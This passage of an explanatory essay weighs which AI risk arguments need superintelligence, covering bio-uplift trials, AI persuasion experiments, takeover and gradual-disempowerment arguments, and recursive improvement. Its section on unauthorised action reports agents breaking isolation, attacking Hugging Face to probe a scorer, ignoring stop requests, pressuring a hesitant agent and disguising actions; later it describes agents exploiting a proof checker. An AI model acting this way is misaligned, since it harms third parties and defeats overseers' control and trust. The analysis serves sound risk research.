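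Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not significant (P = 0.759). But with so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Even if ten people with AI had succeeded, twice as many as in the other group, the difference would not have been significant.

There were some signs of a smaller effect. People with AI did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of statistical significance) and tended to get further through the steps of each task. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

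The benefit is much clearer for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. Some of that advantage evidently disappears when people have to handle equipment and living cells. The misuse argument therefore doesn't require a very capable AI, but it does require a good deal of skill from the person using it, so a test that measures only the AI's answers can overstate the danger. The laboratory result could also become outdated as models improve, and it doesn't show what a trained biologist could do with the same help.

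### Persuasion

Persuasion also needs only text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people that compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

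| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place, but they still lost by about 4 points.

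The AI won largely because it was fast. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12, and the number of claims predicted persuasion very well. Accuracy seemed to matter little, because participants could hardly tell which claims were false. The unrestricted AI is close to Bostrom's speed superintelligence, but in a single skill, so the argument about persuasion doesn't require AGI.

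In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

But the effects faded. Among people Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new decision about donating after four and a half months. The participants were also paid volunteers who gave a stranger about 15 minutes of their attention. A campaign that could talk to millions of people every week might still use this ability to great effect. But moving opinions by 13 points for a while is far short of being able to talk anyone into anything, as some stories about superintelligence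 assume a machine could.

In these experiments people told the AI what to argue for, but an oracle could also influence people without being told to. Genewein and colleagues point out that a system whose only goal is to predict well has an incentive to manipulate its users into asking questions with more predictable answers. As in the bank example, the danger depends on how developers train the system, and even a moderately able system could have this incentive.

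### Unauthorised action

Harm that no person chose or carried out requires an agent, but the agent doesn't have to be superintelligent. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

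Many of these agents had impossible tasks. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but they believed that the automated scorer would also check their methods. METR judged that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that its scorer did not check methods, so the attack did not improve their scores.

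The agents that drove the attack ran on an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products. Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness, so models of this generation were far from outperforming people at everything. The incident required skill in one field, persistence on a hopeless task, and enough access to do damage.

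OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" but also described the swarm as not perfectly coherent, because agents disrupted one another's work and ignored requests to stop. One agent paused after reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then pressured it to go ahead, setting a six-minute deadline.

The two accounts agree on the outline, but they are not fully independent because OpenAI drew partly on METR's work. The evidence about motives is less certain than the evidence that the attack took place. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, they found an agent disguising what it was doing. These were small tests aimed at the scorer, but people rely on the same records.

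### Three versions of the takeover argument

Takeover arguments give a reason why an agent might go from breaking rules to pass a test to trying to take over the world. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, and harder to achieve after someone switches the agent off. Agents with very different goals might therefore all seek money, computers and freedom from interference, a tendency called instrumental convergence. OpenAI saw something like this on a small scale when some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group.

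In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that a system needs three properties to be dangerous in this way:

- *Advanced capability* means that it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion.
- *Agentic planning* means that it makes and carries out plans, using a model of the world, to achieve its objectives.
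- *Strategic awareness* means that this model represents fairly accurately what it could gain from having power over people.

A system could have advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness without being a superintelligence, because it has to excel at only some tasks. Carlsmith's "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?" sets out six premises about the period up to 2070 and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

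| Premise | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
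| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities in the table gives about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. If the systems were god-like, so that nobody could resist them, the fifth premise would be certain and the total would rise to about 13%. It would not rise further because most of the other premises are about which systems people build, what those systems try to do and whether people deploy them. In practice the first premise would also become much less likely, since a god-like system is harder to build than one that only outperforms the best strategists.

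Karnofsky requires less ability from each system. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), he argues that whoever trains the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for a year. Suppose that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that each copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so the number of copies is

10³⁰ ÷ (10¹⁴ × 3.2 × 10⁷) ≈ 310 million.

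If these copies worked together against people, they would be a serious opponent even if none of them was cleverer than a good engineer. This argument depends on what the group can do, and the group may count as a superintelligence even though each copy is only at human level. Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances, and Bostrom would call such a group a collective superintelligence if it outperformed human organisations in enough areas.

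It also relies on the copies having the same goal and somewhere to run. The Hugging Face incident is relevant to both. The agents cooperated, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, but they also interfered with each other. They ran entirely on computers that people could switch off, but people would have to know there was a reason to do so, and OpenAI's monitoring didn't flag the activity until 19 July, eight days after the attack began.

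Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the takeover argument assumes a superintelligence, and it depends on the disputed claim that greater ability would lead to power. A takeover requires less ability when people have already handed more control to AI systems. A lone system in a sealed, well-guarded laboratory might need almost unlimited ability. But if AI systems already wrote most software, ran the factories and planned military operations, they might need only human-level ability and a shared aim.

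God-like ability is therefore necessary only when the system starts with almost nothing and people are determined to stop it. It also supports the stronger conclusion that resistance would certainly fail, but someone who thinks a 5% risk is unacceptable doesn't need that conclusion.

### Losing influence without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe how people could lose control even if no AI ever tried to take it. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

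1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
2. AI becomes a cheaper substitute for people in these roles.
3. Institutions then have less reason to serve people, and competitors overtake the ones that keep relying on them.
4. A loss of influence in one area weakens people in the others, for example when companies with few employees use their wealth to shape the law.
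5. People eventually have too little influence left to reverse the process.

Suppose a government gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages. If it lets its workers become poor or sick, it soon runs short of money. If automation reduces that share to 5% and the rest comes from data centres, the government loses very little revenue by neglecting its workers.

This argument doesn't require any single system to be superior to people or to be an agent with its own goals. The AI Impacts definition of HLMI, which includes cost, fits it better than any definition of superintelligence. Even that definition is stricter than necessary, because an employer may choose a machine that does slightly worse work than a person at a hundredth of the price. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of four each year. At that rate, work that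 costs $1 billion today would cost about $240,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten, even if the best models never improved. An oracle could also contribute to the risk if executives and ministers got used to doing whatever it advised.

People would still have votes and property, and could tax the machines' owners and share the proceeds, which might well work. But Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues worry that the process would weaken the institutions that keep votes and property secure. States that live on oil money offer a rough comparison. Many of them neglect their citizens, but Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, does not. This suggests that the outcome depends a good deal on the institutions people set up beforehand. There is little direct evidence, because the argument concerns a degree of automation that no country has reached.

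### From weak AGI to superintelligence

If weak AGI led to superintelligence within months, arguments that depend on superintelligence would become urgent as soon as weak AGI appeared. Metaculus forecasters put the median interval between the two at a little over two years, but with an enormous spread. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes to superintelligence but don't give a date. Their starting point is AGI at the level of a median human, which is already more capable than many systems that would count as weak AGI.

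- *Scaling* means larger models, more data and more computing power. It isn't clear how much extra ability each increase would buy. But if millions of human-level systems ran much faster than people, the whole might be an ASI even if no single system improved.
- *New paradigms* are methods as different from today's as today's are from those of 20 years ago. Nobody can forecast them. The report finds fairly broad agreement that current methods won't reach human-level AGI without additions such as learning that continues after training, the ability for which GPT-5 scored zero.
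- *Collectives* are groups of AGIs that divide up work, perhaps as fully automated companies. An AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, so the company would need fewer layers of management. Human groups gain a lot from having different specialists, and it is unknown whether copies of one model would gain as much.
- *Recursive improvement* means that AI helps to make better AI. It can do so by improving designs and code, by producing data and tools that later systems learn from, or by specialising and using the savings to grow.

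These routes can operate at the same time and reinforce each other. Genewein and colleagues also list seven obstacles that could slow them down and a possible counter to each.

| Friction | Possible counter |
|---|---|
| Developers run out of good data | Simulations and data that AI systems generate themselves |
| Money, chips and energy can't grow fast enough | Income from AI and more efficient methods |
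| Neural networks of the present kind aren't enough | Research into other methods, with AI's help |
| Research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out | Very large numbers of AI researchers |
| AI can recombine human concepts but not form new ones | Learning directly from the physical world; large collectives |
| Nobody can reliably evaluate superhuman systems | AI that helps to create tests and monitor behaviour |
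| Governments or companies deliberately slow down | Economic and military competition |

The friction about concepts comes from Alexander Lerchner, one of the report's authors. He hypothesizes that computation alone can't discover basic new concepts, because something that experiences the world has to connect physical reality to symbols first. The report's thought experiment is a modern language model trained on as much text as today's models, but all of it from before Newton. It seems very unlikely that this model would arrive at general relativity, because it would lack ideas such as calculus and universal gravitation. If Lerchner is right, a single system might stay near the human level, although a large collective could still go further.

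Genewein and colleagues cite the Hugging Face incident as an example of the evaluation problem. Under strong pressure to get a high score, agents look for whatever the scorer fails to check. If people can't tell real improvement from cheating, recursive improvement may stall, or it may produce systems that are very good at cheating. The report also describes a more hopeful case, a simulated mathematics conference where one agent found a flaw in the automatic proof checker and others copied the trick. Some agents exposed the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and eventually organised a boycott.

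The balance between these forces can determine whether AI progress explodes or slows down. Suppose each doubling of AI's ability also doubles the speed of research, but the next doubling takes r times as much research as the last. Each doubling then takes r/2 times as long as the one before. If r = 1.5 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take 9 months and about 7. The total time never exceeds 48 months, however many doublings follow, so ability would explode until some other limit stopped it. If r = 3, the next two take 18 months and 27, and progress slows even though AI does all the research.

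Nobody knows r for AI research. In computer chips, keeping up the historical pace of improvement takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If effective computing power grew tenfold a year, which is Genewein and colleagues' figure, developers could run 18 times as many artificial researchers after about 15 months. These researchers would still have to wait for experiments and for factories to make new chips.

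There is evidence that AI is speeding up its own development, but it is hard to estimate by how much. AI systems have found faster methods for multiplying matrices, a basic operation in training, and have improved the circuits of chips in production. They have also translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. These cases show that AI can do useful parts of the work. Neither they nor METR's time horizons measure how much sooner the next model arrives as a result. Sarma and colleagues consider AI's acceleration of AI research the leading indicator most relevant to sudden gains, and they think only the companies are well placed to track it.

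### Time to learn

If the interval were long, people could learn from weak AGI before anything stronger existed. They could investigate incidents like the one in July, find out which safeguards fail, and pass laws informed by experience. If the interval were only a few months, most of that would come too late, and a company that planned separately for AGI and superintelligence might have to deal with both at once. The distinction would then be less useful for safety. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative systems arrived in the late 2020s, and suggest choosing warning signs in advance, such as AI automating more than half of AI research.

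But the length of the interval matters much less for risks that don't need superintelligence. Misuse, persuasion and unauthorised action can all happen before the interval begins, and gradual disempowerment could continue even if superintelligence never arrived.

| Argument | Least capable system it requires | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons | An oracle with expert knowledge of one subject, and a person able to use it | No significant benefit to novices in the laboratory with mid-2025 models; a large benefit on computer-based tasks |
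| Persuasion | A system that only produces text, but very quickly | AI beat expert humans; most of the effect faded within months |
| Unauthorised action | A persistent agent with skill in one field and some access | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 |
| Takeover (Carlsmith) | An agent that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at some tasks that bring it | Agents have planned and sought access, but to pass a test; no evidence of a bid for lasting power |
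| Takeover (Karnofsky) | A very large number of human-level agents with a shared aim | Agents cooperated without permission, though not very coherently |
| Takeover by a lone system with few resources | A superintelligence, perhaps a god-like one if people are alert | Theoretical arguments only |
| Gradual disempowerment | Many systems that do most work more cheaply than people; no agent with its own goals | Falling costs; no country has reached the degree of automation it assumes |
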